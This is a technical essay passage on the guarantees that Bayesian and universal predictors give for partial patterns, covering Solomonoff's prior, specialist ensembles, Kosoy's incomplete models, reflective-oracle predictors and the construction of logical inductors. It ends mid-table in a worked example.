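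If the errors in the universal prior M's predictions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum grows without bound, but their squares sum to about 1.64. A learner who picks each bit at random with M's probabilities should therefore expect infinitely many mistakes on such a sequence, even though a learner who always picks the more probable bit makes finitely many.

M's log loss on each bit is at least as large as its error, so its total log loss on the even bits can also be infinite. A predictor that is certain of every even bit and treats the odd bits as coin flips has no loss on the even bits. M dominates this predictor, so when M's loss on the even bits is infinite, it must offset that loss by predicting the odd bits better than chance. The mixture of P and H also offset its loss on the pattern with better predictions elsewhere, but M's errors on the pattern tend to zero.

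### The game behind the proofs

Bauwens and Kuznetsov derive these bounds from a game that Andreev and Kumok introduced. Two players, Alice and Bob, play on the tree of all finite strings. Alice has one unit of weight to distribute among the strings. Bob has one unit of flow, which starts at the empty string and moves toward longer ones, so the flow through x0 and x1 together can't exceed the flow through x. They take turns, and neither can take back what they have placed. Alice wins if, along some branch, the sum of (weight/flow)^γ exceeds a fixed target.

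Alice's weight on x represents the probability that M gives to breaking the pattern immediately after x. A sequence can first break the pattern at only one place, so these probabilities sum to at most one. Bob's flow represents the probability of reaching x. The estimates of M only rise, so the players can only add to their totals.

Suppose Bob has a computable strategy that always wins, and Alice copies the rising estimates of M. Bob's final flow is then a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so M dominates it, and M's errors are at most a constant times the ratios in the game. The constant is about 2^k because Bob's strategy has to include the pattern's program. Solomonoff's bound uses the logarithm of such a factor, which is proportional to k, but here the factor multiplies the errors directly, so the bound is exponential in k.

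Bob tolerates small ratios until a branch has too many of them. Whenever i(i+1)2^i strings on one branch have ratios above 2^−i, he sends just enough flow down the branch to bring one of those ratios down to 2^−i. Each unit of flow passes through all those strings and offsets 2^−i units of weight at each, or i(i+1) units in total. Alice has only one unit of weight, so Bob sends at most 1/(i(i+1)) units of flow for each level i, and these amounts sum to 1. Along any branch, the squares of the ratios between 2^−i and 2^(1−i) contribute at most 4i(i+1)/2^i, for a total of at most 32 over all levels. The few ratios above 1 need a separate adjustment. Without squaring, the bound at each level is 2i(i+1), and the sum of these bounds diverges.

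Alice can exploit this when γ = 1, but only by placing her weight in stages. If she placed it all at once, Bob could divide the flow at each fork in proportion to the weight on each side, and no branch would total more than 1. To exceed 1, Andreev and Kumok have her begin with a weight of 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. Bob must then send at least 1/2 through 0. If he sends more, she puts her remaining 1/2 on the string 1, where less than 1/2 of the flow is left. If he sends exactly 1/2, all of it has to continue to 00, and she can put 1/4 on 01. Bob must then raise the flow through 0 to at least 0.854, which leaves at most 0.146 for the string 1. She puts her last 1/4 there, for a ratio of at least 1.7. On longer trees, she can make the sum as large as she likes.

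### Learning labels for arbitrary inputs

Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain a much better bound for *online classification*, in which a learner repeatedly receives an input, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label. Their example is separating black-and-white films from colour ones. A short program could do this, but a realistic probability law for films would be very complicated, and Solomonoff's bound for the whole sequence would include that complexity.

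Suppose a k-bit program computes the labels within some fixed computable time limit. For every γ above 1 and any sequence of inputs,

the sum of (error)^γ over the labels ≤ constant × k^(1+γ) × (log k)^(2γ).

For squared errors and k = 20, the bound is about 2.8 million times a constant that depends on the time limit. The exponential bound was 1.8 × 10¹⁷ times the same constant.

The improvement comes from the *halving algorithm*, which predicts the label given by most of the remaining classifiers. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with fewer than 2^k classifiers the algorithm makes fewer than k mistakes. Bauwens and Kuznetsov adapt the idea to group all the classifiers' trees into k families, so Bob can play k games instead of one per classifier. This works because every classifier makes predictions at the same positions, which is not true of patterns in general. The time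 limit lets Bob list the classifiers without waiting for programs that never produce an output.

The plain sum of errors can still grow without limit, even if the correct label is always 0. A different prior avoids this by taking the inputs as given and assigning probabilities only to the labels. Its total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the inputs are and without any time limit. The proof is essentially Solomonoff's, except that hypotheses gain or lose weight only on the labels. M learns more slowly because it must also predict the inputs, and a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the inputs well and then predict the labels badly. However, the different prior requires someone to specify in advance which bits are labels, which nobody can do for a pattern that the learner has yet to discover.

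### Random patterns and pairs of unseen bits

All these theorems concern patterns that fix certain bits exactly. Suppose instead that each even bit is a 1 with probability 0.7, independently of everything else, while the odd bits are arbitrary. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether M's forecasts for the even bits converge to 0.7, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not answer the question. The 2011 proof does not directly apply, because it relies on halting a program when its output first contradicts the pattern, and no single bit contradicts a 70% chance.

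The halting step also requires f to output a signal when it makes no prediction. Consider a sequence in which bit i is 1 if the ith program halts. A computer can confirm each 1 by running the program, but it may wait forever at a 0. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such patterns. They prove it when f halts on every prefix of the sequence that actually occurs, even if f runs forever on other strings.

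Vanessa Kosoy's objection to using the universal prior for mathematics also remains, because no theorem here guarantees that two bits known to be equal get the same probability before either is seen.

Suppose a computable rule makes bit j equal to an earlier bit i, and M gives bit i a 0.6 chance of being 1. Suppose also that M would give bit j a 0.99 chance of being 1 if bit i were 1, and a 0.30 chance if bit i were 0. Before either bit is known, M gives bit j a 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.714 chance of being 1, even though the two bits are always equal. The convergence theorem limits M's errors only along the sequence that occurs, so if bit i turns out to be 1, M's excellent forecast of bit j is compatible with a bad forecast in the case where bit i is 0. M might therefore give different probabilities to two conjectures known to be equivalent for as long as both remain open.

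## Guarantees for hypotheses that predict only some of the data

In each of the failures worked out by hand, a hypothesis gained or lost influence over predictions of the even bits because of its predictions for the odd ones. The smallest change to Bayes' rule that prevents this is to allow *partial hypotheses*, which make predictions at some positions and none at the others. The hypothesis "every even bit is 1" then needs no predictions for the odd bits.

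### The specialist algorithm

*Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) shows how to combine partial hypotheses, which it calls *specialists*. One application is sorting news articles into categories such as politics, weather and sports. About 100,000 words might serve as clues, but most matter only in the few articles that contain them, so the specialist for each word predicts only when that word appears.

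At each bit, the algorithm does the following:

1. Forecast with the weighted average of the hypotheses that predict at this position, dividing by their total weight.
2. Observe the bit, and multiply the weight of each of those hypotheses by its probability for that bit, divided by the ensemble's probability for it.
3. Leave all other weights unchanged.

The second step is Bayes' rule as before. The ensemble's forecast is the average of the forecasts from the hypotheses that predicted, so the update redistributes weight among those hypotheses without changing their total. If every hypothesis abstains, the ensemble needs a default. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a version of the algorithm in a proof, with a fixed answer as the default.

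Suppose the sequence is all zeros, the even rule predicts only that the even bits are 0, and the odd rule predicts only that the odd bits are 0. Exactly one rule predicts each bit, and it does so with certainty. The ensemble is therefore right from the first bit, whereas the old mixture stayed at 3/4 and 2/3 forever.

Adding a fair coin that predicts every bit gives three hypotheses, each with a starting weight of 1/3. At bit 1 the odd rule and the coin predict, and the forecast of a 0 is 3/4. When the 0 arrives, the odd rule's weight rises to 4/9, the coin's falls to 2/9, and the even rule's stays at 1/3. As more 0s arrive, the forecast is 0.80 at bit 2, 0.88 at bit 3 and 0.92 at bit 4.

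### The bound and its proof

Suppose a partial hypothesis starts with weight w and is certain and right whenever it predicts. Each time, the update divides its weight by the ensemble's probability for the bit that occurred. If those probabilities are q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, the hypothesis's weight after n predictions is

w/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

The weights sum to 1, so no single weight can exceed 1. The product of the q's is therefore at least w, and taking logarithms gives

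−ln q₁ − ln q₂ − … − ln qₙ ≤ ln(1/w).

The left side is the ensemble's total log loss on the bits that the hypothesis predicts. The bound has the same form as the one for a world of positive probability, but it requires no assumptions about the other bits, so the whole sequence can have prior probability zero.

A fallible hypothesis has a similar guarantee. Each update multiplies its weight by the probability it gave the observed bit and divides by the probability the ensemble gave that bit. So on the bits the hypothesis predicts, the ensemble's total log loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the hypothesis's starting weight. A hypothesis also gains little influence by predicting only easy bits. If the ensemble already gives the right bit a probability of 0.99, the weight of a hypothesis that gives it a probability of 1 grows by only about 1%.

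The guarantee also covers probabilistic patterns. Suppose each even bit is 1 with probability 0.7, regardless of the earlier bits, and a partial hypothesis that states this starts with weight 1/3. The ensemble's expected excess loss on the even bits is then at most ln 3. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds squared differences by divergence, the expected sum of the squared differences between its forecasts for those bits and 0.7 is at most (ln 3)/2, or about 0.55. On average, fewer than 55 of these forecasts will differ from 0.7 by more than 0.1, even if an adversary chooses the odd bits.

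Freund and colleagues state their theorem for weighted combinations of specialists because there may be no specialist that predicts everywhere. In the coin example, the even and odd rules are both always right, but their weights can't both approach 1. The ensemble still learns to predict the whole sequence, although none of its hypotheses describes all of it. The product of the two rules' weights starts at 1/9 and can't exceed 1/4, so the ensemble's total loss is at most ln(9/4), or about 0.81.

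### The false forecasts, rerun

In Garrabrant's example, every even bit is 1, and hypothesis G predicts the odd bits perfectly but periodically gives an even bit only a 0.1 chance of being 1. Its rival R predicts the even bits perfectly but treats the odd bits as coin flips, so it loses nearly all its weight. Let E be the partial hypothesis that every even bit is 1. If E replaces R, with R's initial weight of 0.999, then only G predicts the odd bits, and it gains no weight by predicting them correctly. The forecast probability that an even bit is 1 therefore never falls below 0.999.

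Keeping R in the ensemble gives G a competitor at the odd bits, so G can gain weight there. In the table, E, G and R each start with weight 1/3, and G again makes a false forecast at every fourth even bit.

| G's false forecast | Position in the sequence | E's weight just before | Ensemble's forecast of the true bit, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 0.333 | 0.435 |
| 2nd | 16 | 0.766 | 0.797 |
| 3rd | 24 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
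| 4th | 32 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Without E, these forecasts fell toward 0.1. With E, the total loss on the even bits is at most ln 3, or 1.099, and the four in the table already account for 1.098. A forecast below 0.9 adds more than 0.105 to that total, so at most ten even bits can receive one, whatever other hypotheses are in the ensemble and whenever they err. If E's starting weight were 1/1000, the limit would be 65.

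E's large weight doesn't affect the forecasts at odd bits, because E abstains there. At bit 33, E holds over 99.9% of the weight, but the forecast comes entirely from G and R and gives the true bit a probability of 0.93.

This fix works only if the ensemble contains the right partial hypothesis. The mixture of P and H also failed on the even bits. The simplest fix there is for H to abstain on those bits, which leaves P's forecasts unchanged. If H still treats them as coin flips, the ensemble needs E as well.

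### Abstaining means adopting the ensemble's forecast

The algorithm looks like a departure from Bayes, since a hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has to give a probability for every bit. In *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, Chernov and Vovk (2009) arrived at the same algorithm from a different setting, in which each expert chooses the loss function used to score the forecaster and may change it at every step. An expert abstains by choosing a loss function that is always zero. Their method gives the same ln(1/w) guarantee for log loss, and a similar one for a wide class of other losses.

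Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth (2012), in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, credit Chernov and Vovk with the idea that makes the algorithm Bayesian: assign each abstaining hypothesis the ensemble's own forecast. This sounds circular, because the ensemble's forecast is an average that includes the abstainers. But let W be the total weight of the hypotheses that predict, a their weighted average forecast, and q the ensemble's forecast. Then

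q = W × a + (1 − W) × q,

and if W is above zero, the only solution is q = a. The ensemble forecasts as if the abstainers were absent. Ordinary Bayes' rule then multiplies an abstainer's weight by q/q, which is 1, so its weight doesn't change.

In the betting market, this is the bettor who adopts the market price and stakes nothing. Once hypotheses may refer to the price, E becomes the complete hypothesis that the even bits are 1 and the odd bits have whatever probability the ensemble gives them. The ensemble dominates E, and because both assign the same probabilities to the odd bits, the usual bound from dominance applies to the even bits alone.

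The specialist algorithm is therefore exactly Bayesian, though over an unusual set of hypotheses, while cousin_it required only that a good method be approximately Bayesian. Adding a member to the ensemble changes what E implies about the odd bits, so nobody can write down the completed hypotheses one at a time before choosing the ensemble.

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls this the "abstention trick" and applies it to experts who join late, treating them as specialists who abstained until they arrived. The forward-looking version of open-minded Bayesianism protects the true hypothesis from hypotheses added later in the same way.

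Partial hypotheses can also save much computation. Koolen and colleagues consider data that fall into segments, where a few of many candidate models take turns predicting well. A full hypothesis specifies which model to use at every moment, and running Bayes over all such schedules is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. A specialist specifies only when to use one particular model. With suitable starting weights, updating the exponentially many specialists requires tracking only two numbers per model. The resulting bound is somewhat weaker because it penalizes each switch twice, once when the old model's specialist stops predicting and again when the new one's starts.

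### Sets of probability laws as hypotheses

At each position, a specialist makes either a complete prediction or none, so it can't express knowing only that the next number will be odd. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, allows such partial knowledge by making each hypothesis a set of probability laws. The set for "every even bit is 1" contains every law under which the even bits are certain to be 1, whatever probabilities it assigns to the odd bits. Kosoy calls such a set an *incomplete model* and requires it to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two laws in the set is also in the set.

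Another of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations, each with a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This holds for any process observed through a faulty sensor that outputs a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. The model rules out some forecasts at every step but never narrows them to one.

Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of incomplete models, each a set of probability laws, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability one to every set in the collection that contains the true law. The proof assumes mild technical conditions. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the law from within the set and reacts to the forecasts.

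The proof adapts the betting argument behind logical induction. Suppose every probability law in a model gives the next bit at least a 0.6 chance of being 1, and the forecast is 0.5. A gambler who buys a bet on 1 at that price expects to gain at least 0.1 per unit staked under every one of those laws. Kosoy shows that a forecaster can always choose probabilities at which the gamblers as a group make no profit, so no gambler with a finite budget can win without limit. The forecasts therefore cannot keep straying from a true model, because one of the gamblers would then win without limit.

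The theorem also covers pairs of unseen bits that are known to be equal, which no result for the universal prior does. Kosoy applies it to Hutter's sequence of repeated bits. The forecast probability that the two bits of a future pair are equal converges to 1, for any fixed number of pairs ahead. If the probability that the two bits differ is below 0.01, the probability that the first is 1 and the probability that the second is 1 are within 0.01 of each other.

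The guarantee is weaker for forecasts further into the future. The choice of forecaster depends on how far ahead its forecasts need to be reliable, whereas the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins covers the entire infinite future at once. This guarantee also includes no rate of convergence and does not address computing time.

Kosoy and Diffractor later developed *infra-Bayesianism*, which extends incomplete models from forecasting to decision-making. An infra-Bayesian agent values a plan by its expected result under the worst law in the set. If the agent knows only that the even bits are 1, it values a bet that the next even bit is 1 at the full prize and a bet on either value of an odd bit at nothing. Updating each law separately could lead the agent to abandon a plan it initially judged best. Its hypotheses therefore also include the probability that each law gave to the data so far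 and what the agent stood to gain in histories that did not occur.

### A universal predictor that contains its own edits

Freund's specialists and Kosoy's gamblers must both be given a list of partial hypotheses. In the fellowship project *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (August 2026), Kusum asks whether a universal predictor can learn sub-patterns without such a list. The ordinary universal prior does learn them if it is normalised, but the known bounds on its errors are enormous.

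Kusum's predictor relies on a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that toss coins, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program can use the oracle to check whether another program's chance of printing a 1, or its own, is above some threshold. Suppose a program checks whether its own chance of printing a 1 is above one half, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false, but the oracle may answer at random when the chance exactly equals the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 half the time, so the chance does equal the threshold. Such oracles exist, although no program can compute one. At best, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers.

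Each program with access to the oracle defines a probability law, because if the program might run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to outcomes. Kusum uses an earlier construction, by Cole Wyeth and others, of a predictor that belongs to the class of these laws and dominates every law in it. The ordinary universal prior also belongs to the class it dominates, but no ordinary program can compute its forecasts. Any program with the oracle can compute this predictor's forecasts to any accuracy and use them to build a new hypothesis, which the predictor also dominates.

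For the pattern "every even bit is 1", the *comparison hypothesis* predicts 1 with certainty at the even bits and copies the predictor's probabilities at the odd bits. This is E with its abstentions filled in, but here the class already contains it. If a k-bit program describes the pattern, dominance limits the predictor's total log loss on the even bits to k ln 2 plus a constant, or about 14 plus a constant for k = 20.

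Kusum's main theorem covers any computable rule that sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of a 1 at each step. If the rule says nothing about a bit, the limits are 0 and 1. Let d be the distance from the predictor's forecast to the permitted interval. If the true law obeys the limits and a k-bit program computes them, then

2 × the expected sum of d² ≤ (k + constant) × ln 2.

Here the comparison hypothesis moves each of the predictor's forecasts to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the permitted interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the predictor forecasts 0.5 and the true chance is 0.7. The comparison hypothesis then forecasts 0.6, and its expected log loss is 0.061 lower than the predictor's. Kusum shows that this gain is always at least 2d², where d is the distance from the predictor's forecast to the interval. In this example d is 0.1, so the bound is 0.02. Since dominance caps the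 total gain, the sum of d² over all forecasts is finite, and the forecasts approach the permitted intervals with probability one. For k = 20, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the interval is at most 693 plus a constant.

Setting the two limits equal gives the result for random sub-patterns. If each even bit is a 1 with probability 0.7 and the odd bits are arbitrary, the predictor's forecasts at the even bits converge to 0.7 with probability one. Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether this holds for the ordinary universal prior. Kusum answers the question only for the reflective version.

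An appendix extends the theorem to events that involve the next several bits. When bits come in repeated pairs, the extension implies that the probability of a mismatch, as assigned by the predictor before it sees either bit of the pair, goes to zero. This predictor therefore also gives the two bits nearly equal probabilities in advance. The bound grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of bits involved.

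Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence, not just with probability one. The error on each bit is the difference between the bit and its forecast. These errors are averaged with weights that depend on the forecast, for instance to pick out forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7. If the weights add up to infinity, the average error goes to zero. If it didn't, a hypothesis that shifted the predictor's forecasts slightly in the right direction would keep gaining on the predictor, which would contradict dominance.

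This is compatible with Belot's result that every Bayesian forecaster fails the high-low test on some sequences. The high-low test splits forecasts sharply at one half, whereas Kusum's weights have to be computable from approximate forecasts, so they must vary continuously with the forecasts. On the alternating sequence, the even prior's forecasts were either exactly one half or slightly below. Continuous weights give these two kinds of forecast almost the same weight, so their errors cancel.

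### Closing the class or changing the rule

Garrabrant thought that any success of the universal prior on sub-patterns comes from the closure of its class, not from Bayes' rule. Kusum's proofs support the claim about closure. They use the same combination rule as the mixtures that failed, and the key step in each is that the class contains an edited copy of the predictor's own forecasts.

The ordinary universal prior has a weaker kind of closure. It contains edited copies of each of its programs but doesn't dominate an edited copy of itself. If it did, its total log loss on an always-correct pattern would be finite, but Andreev and Kumok's theorem gives a sequence on which even the plain sum of its errors is infinite. Editing each program separately is enough to make the errors converge to zero, but not to give a bound like Kusum's.

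The second half of the claim is too strong, because closure only ensures that the class contains a good hypothesis. The bound on errors comes from dominance, a property of how mixtures combine their members. An average with fixed weights over the same class would never learn. The specialist algorithm also falls on both sides of the distinction, since it is both a new rule for partial hypotheses and the old rule for completed ones.

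The two approaches behave differently when someone adds a hypothesis from outside. Suppose Kusum's predictor never forecasts the odd bits better than a coin flip would, every even bit is 1, and someone adds to the mixture a version of G with the odd bits built in. The new mixture no longer dominates an edited copy of itself, and G can spoil the forecasts of the even bits infinitely often, as it did with the ordinary universal prior. In a specialist ensemble that includes E, the same G can do only limited damage, because the proof of the bound makes no assumptions about the other members.

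When the list of hypotheses is finite, using specialists also requires far fewer hypotheses than adding edited copies. To protect 20 compatible patterns in a mixture of 10 full hypotheses, the edited-copy approach needs a copy of each hypothesis for every subset of the patterns, about ten million in all, while the specialist algorithm needs 30 hypotheses.

Neither approach gives a computable predictor that learns every computable sub-pattern. If a program lists the partial hypotheses and computes their forecasts and weights, the ensemble's forecasts are computable. Putnam's recipe then produces a computable sequence that the ensemble never predicts better than chance. By the specialist bound, any partial hypothesis on the list that keeps making confident predictions about that sequence must eventually get one wrong. The rule that generates the sequence is a computable pattern that predicts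 every term correctly, so it cannot be on the list.

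## How a logical inductor computes its probabilities

No program can determine, for every sentence of Peano arithmetic, whether a proof of it exists. Therefore no hypothesis that a computer can run gets all of mathematics right, and a Bayesian mixture of such hypotheses does not include a fully correct one. Garrabrant and colleagues set out to assign sensible probabilities to unproved sentences anyway.

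Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7, but this violates standard probability theory. In logic, "if A, then B" holds whenever B is true. If the digit is a 7, the claim follows from any sentence, including 1 + 1 = 2. A sentence must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the claim must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2.

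Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses a theorem he credits to Haim Gaifman to explain the difficulty. If probabilities obey the usual rules and every axiom has probability 1, then the probability of each sentence is the chance that it holds in a randomly chosen model of the axioms. A theorem holds in every model, so it has probability 1 before anyone proves it. Such probabilities can express doubt about sentences that the axioms leave open, but not about the digits of π.

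Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* points out that a program could trivially assign probabilities by searching through all proofs, giving proved sentences probability 1, refuted sentences probability 0, and all others one half. It is harder to do better than one half before a sentence is proved or refuted. For example, a slow program can't output both 0 and 1, so the probabilities that it outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 should add up to at most 1 even while it is still running.

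In 2012, Abram Demski proposed drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that this process eventually keeps it. A computer can approximate these probabilities, and they obey the usual rules of probability in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say the main advantage of their method is that its probabilities become reasonable sooner, before proofs are found. Hutter and others published another prior in 2013, but Sawin and Demski proved that no computer can approximate it.

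The probabilities in Garrabrant's 2015 algorithm could fail to settle. A commenter noted that memorising a logical fact helped a program with so many later questions that the benefit outweighed the penalty for a longer program.

### Theorems, prices and trades

Logical induction starts with a *deductive process*, a program that outputs theorems day by day. By day n it has output a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, and it never removes any. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

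If all sentences are put in a list, a world is again an infinite sequence of bits, each recording whether one sentence is true or false. A world is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can't make both a sentence and its negation true, but it may still be impossible for deeper reasons. For example, some plausible worlds make "1 + 1 = 2" false until the released theorems settle it. The test is weak, but a computer can carry it out for any finite set of sentences.

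Each day, a *market* gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, and this price is the sentence's probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 in worlds where the sentence is true and nothing in the others. At a price of 0.75, traders can buy or sell any number of shares for 75 cents each.

A *trading strategy* for day n is a list of sentences, each with a formula for the number of shares to buy. A negative number means selling. The formulas can combine fixed numbers with prices from that day and any earlier day, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and a form of division that never divides by zero.

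One such strategy compares a sentence φ with "not not φ". It buys shares of the cheaper one and sells the same number of shares of the other, with the number equal to the difference between their prices in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents, the strategy buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the profit of one cent is certain.

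A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The theory covers only traders for which some program can write the strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The program writes formulas rather than finished orders, so the market can set its prices after reading the formulas.

### When a trader exploits a market

A trader's *plausible net worth* is the value of its cash and shares in a plausible world. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the deductive process releases the sentence on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent $9.50, so it is $9.50 behind in worlds where the sentence is false and $9.50 ahead in worlds where it is true. On day 20 the worlds where the sentence is false stop being plausible, and the trader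 is $10 ahead in all the others, which grows to $500 by day 1,000.

A trader *exploits* a market if the trader's net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The trader in the example exploits its market, since it is never more than $9.50 behind. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. The prices of such a market are a *logical inductor*.

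The lower limit rules out gains that come only from taking ever larger risks. Suppose a trader pays 50 cents every day for a share in a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Its possible gains grow without limit, but so do its possible losses, so it doesn't exploit the market.

A trader can profit from such sentences in other ways. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process has released "φ or ψ", at least one set of shares is worth $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof. If the prices never change, it can repeat this and exploit the market.

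The logical induction criterion weakens a standard that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to defend the rules of probability. They argued that anyone who breaks the rules will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the other party doesn't can arrange a sure win. As Yuan puts it, the criterion lets a bookmaker with limited computing time win something, but not win arbitrarily large amounts without taking arbitrarily large risks.

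The criterion is more demanding the more mathematical judgement a trader can capture. In the comments on Yuan's post, David Corfield argued that mathematicians' confidence in a conjecture often rests on analogies, and he expected little from the theory on this subject. Benson-Tilsen replied that a logical inductor learns from any analogy that links two efficiently listed sequences of sentences. Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take this form. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if people have some procedure for making accurate creative leaps, presumably a polynomial-time trader can use it too, which forces the prices to become at least as accurate. This assumes that a fast program could imitate the procedure, which nobody in the discussion tried to show.

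### Why orders must vary continuously with prices

Peano arithmetic can express sentences about a computable market's own prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true, and a trader who buys a share gains more than 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false, and a trader who sells a share gains at least 50 cents. If a trader were allowed to follow this rule with a new sentence of this kind each day, it would exploit every market, and no logical inductor could exist.

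The permitted formulas exclude this trader because they are all continuous, so a small enough change in a price makes only a small change in the order. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between. At exactly 50 cents it trades nothing, so if the market sets that price, χ is false but the trader makes no money. Narrowing the gap between 49 and 51 cents doesn't help, because the trader still places no order at some price in the gap.

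Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as limited precision, since a trader can't react to arbitrarily small differences in price. A trader can still sell χ at every price, but that strategy can also fail. If this were the only trader, the market could set the price at zero. That would make χ true, and the trader would lose $1 on each share.

### Budgets

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of prices that meets the criterion, using an algorithm that combines all polynomial-time traders into a single *trading firm* and then chooses prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. The algorithm must first limit each trader's losses. Otherwise, one trader's losses could offset another's gains, and a firm that broke even might contain a trader that was exploiting the market.

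The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy with budget b places the trader's original orders as long as they cannot put it more than b dollars behind in any plausible world. If an order could lose more than the copy has left, the copy places only a fraction of it:

fraction = (budget + net worth so far) ÷ (possible loss on the new order)

It calculates this for every plausible world in which the order would lose too much, and uses the smallest result. Suppose a copy with a $1 budget is 60 cents behind in some plausible world, and the new order could lose 80 cents there. The copy has 40 cents left in that world, so it places half the order.

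After such a cut, the copy never trades again, even if later theorems show that the trader was right. This does no lasting harm, because the trader also has copies with larger budgets. If a trader's net loss always stays below b dollars, its copy with budget b makes every trade in full.

### One firm for all traders

The firm needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, but no program can determine in general which programs run in polynomial time. The algorithm instead lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program once it has used the steps the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it trades nothing that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list. The kth trader joins on day k, so the firm includes only finitely many traders on any day.

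The firm adds up the orders of all the copies, and the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b). That copy can lose at most b dollars, so the firm's total loss is at most

the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b = $2.

This sum can be computed even though it covers infinitely many budgets. On any given day, all sufficiently large budgets have no effect, so the copies with those budgets place the same orders and a single term can represent them.

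If any trader exploits the market, the firm does too. Suppose trader k is never as much as b dollars behind after joining. The firm always makes 2^−(k+b) of its trades, while all the other copies together can lose at most $2. Therefore

firm's net worth ≥ 2^−(k+b) × (trader's net worth) − 2.

If the trader's gains have no upper limit, the firm's gains have none either, and the firm never loses more than $2. It is therefore enough to find prices that limit the firm's gains.

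### Setting the prices

A procedure called the *market maker* sets the prices. To prove that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. With m sentences, each set of prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the adjustment maps the cube to itself. The adjustment is continuous because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

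At that point, for each sentence, the firm either makes no trade, buys shares at $1 or sells them at $0. It can't profit, because a share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational prices, so the market maker tries sets of rational prices one after another until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. By continuity, such prices exist near the fixed point. To test a set of prices for m sentences, the market maker only has to check the 2ᵐ ways of making them true or false. The firm's total gains over all days are at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1.

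Combining this with the inequality for the firm gives

trader's net worth < 3 × 2^(k+b).

If the tenth trader on the list never falls $5 behind, it can gain at most $98,304. Every polynomial-time trader with bounded losses has a similar limit on its gains, so none of them exploits the market.

Oscar Cunningham noted in a comment on Yuan's post that the firm is computable but does not run in polynomial time. The algorithm can anticipate every polynomial-time trader because it uses far more computation than any of them. The algorithm is also not circular, because the firm's formulas for each day depend only on earlier prices, and the market maker has those formulas before it sets the new prices.

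### Two traders and one sentence

A small example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose the firm consists of two traders, the first and second on the list, and includes only their copies with $1 budgets. Both begin trading in a sentence φ on day 10. At price p, trader 1 orders 0.9 − p shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. Trader 2 orders 0.3 − p shares. Their weights are 2⁻² = 1/4 and 2⁻³ = 1/8, so the firm's order is

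1/4 × (0.9 − p) + 1/8 × (0.3 − p) = 0.2625 − 0.375p.

This is zero at p = 0.70. At that price, trader 1 buys 0.2 shares and trader 2 sells 0.4. After weighting, each order comes to 0.05 shares, so the two cancel.

A price of 0.69 is not close enough on day 10. At that price, the firm would buy 0.00375 shares and gain 31 cents a share if φ were true, for a total of about $0.00116. This exceeds the market maker's limit of 2⁻¹⁰, or about $0.00098.

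Now suppose the deductive process releases φ on day 16, and the market maker finds the exact fixed point every day.

| Days | Status of φ | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Price of φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | Open | Buys 0.2 | Sells 0.4 | 0.70 |
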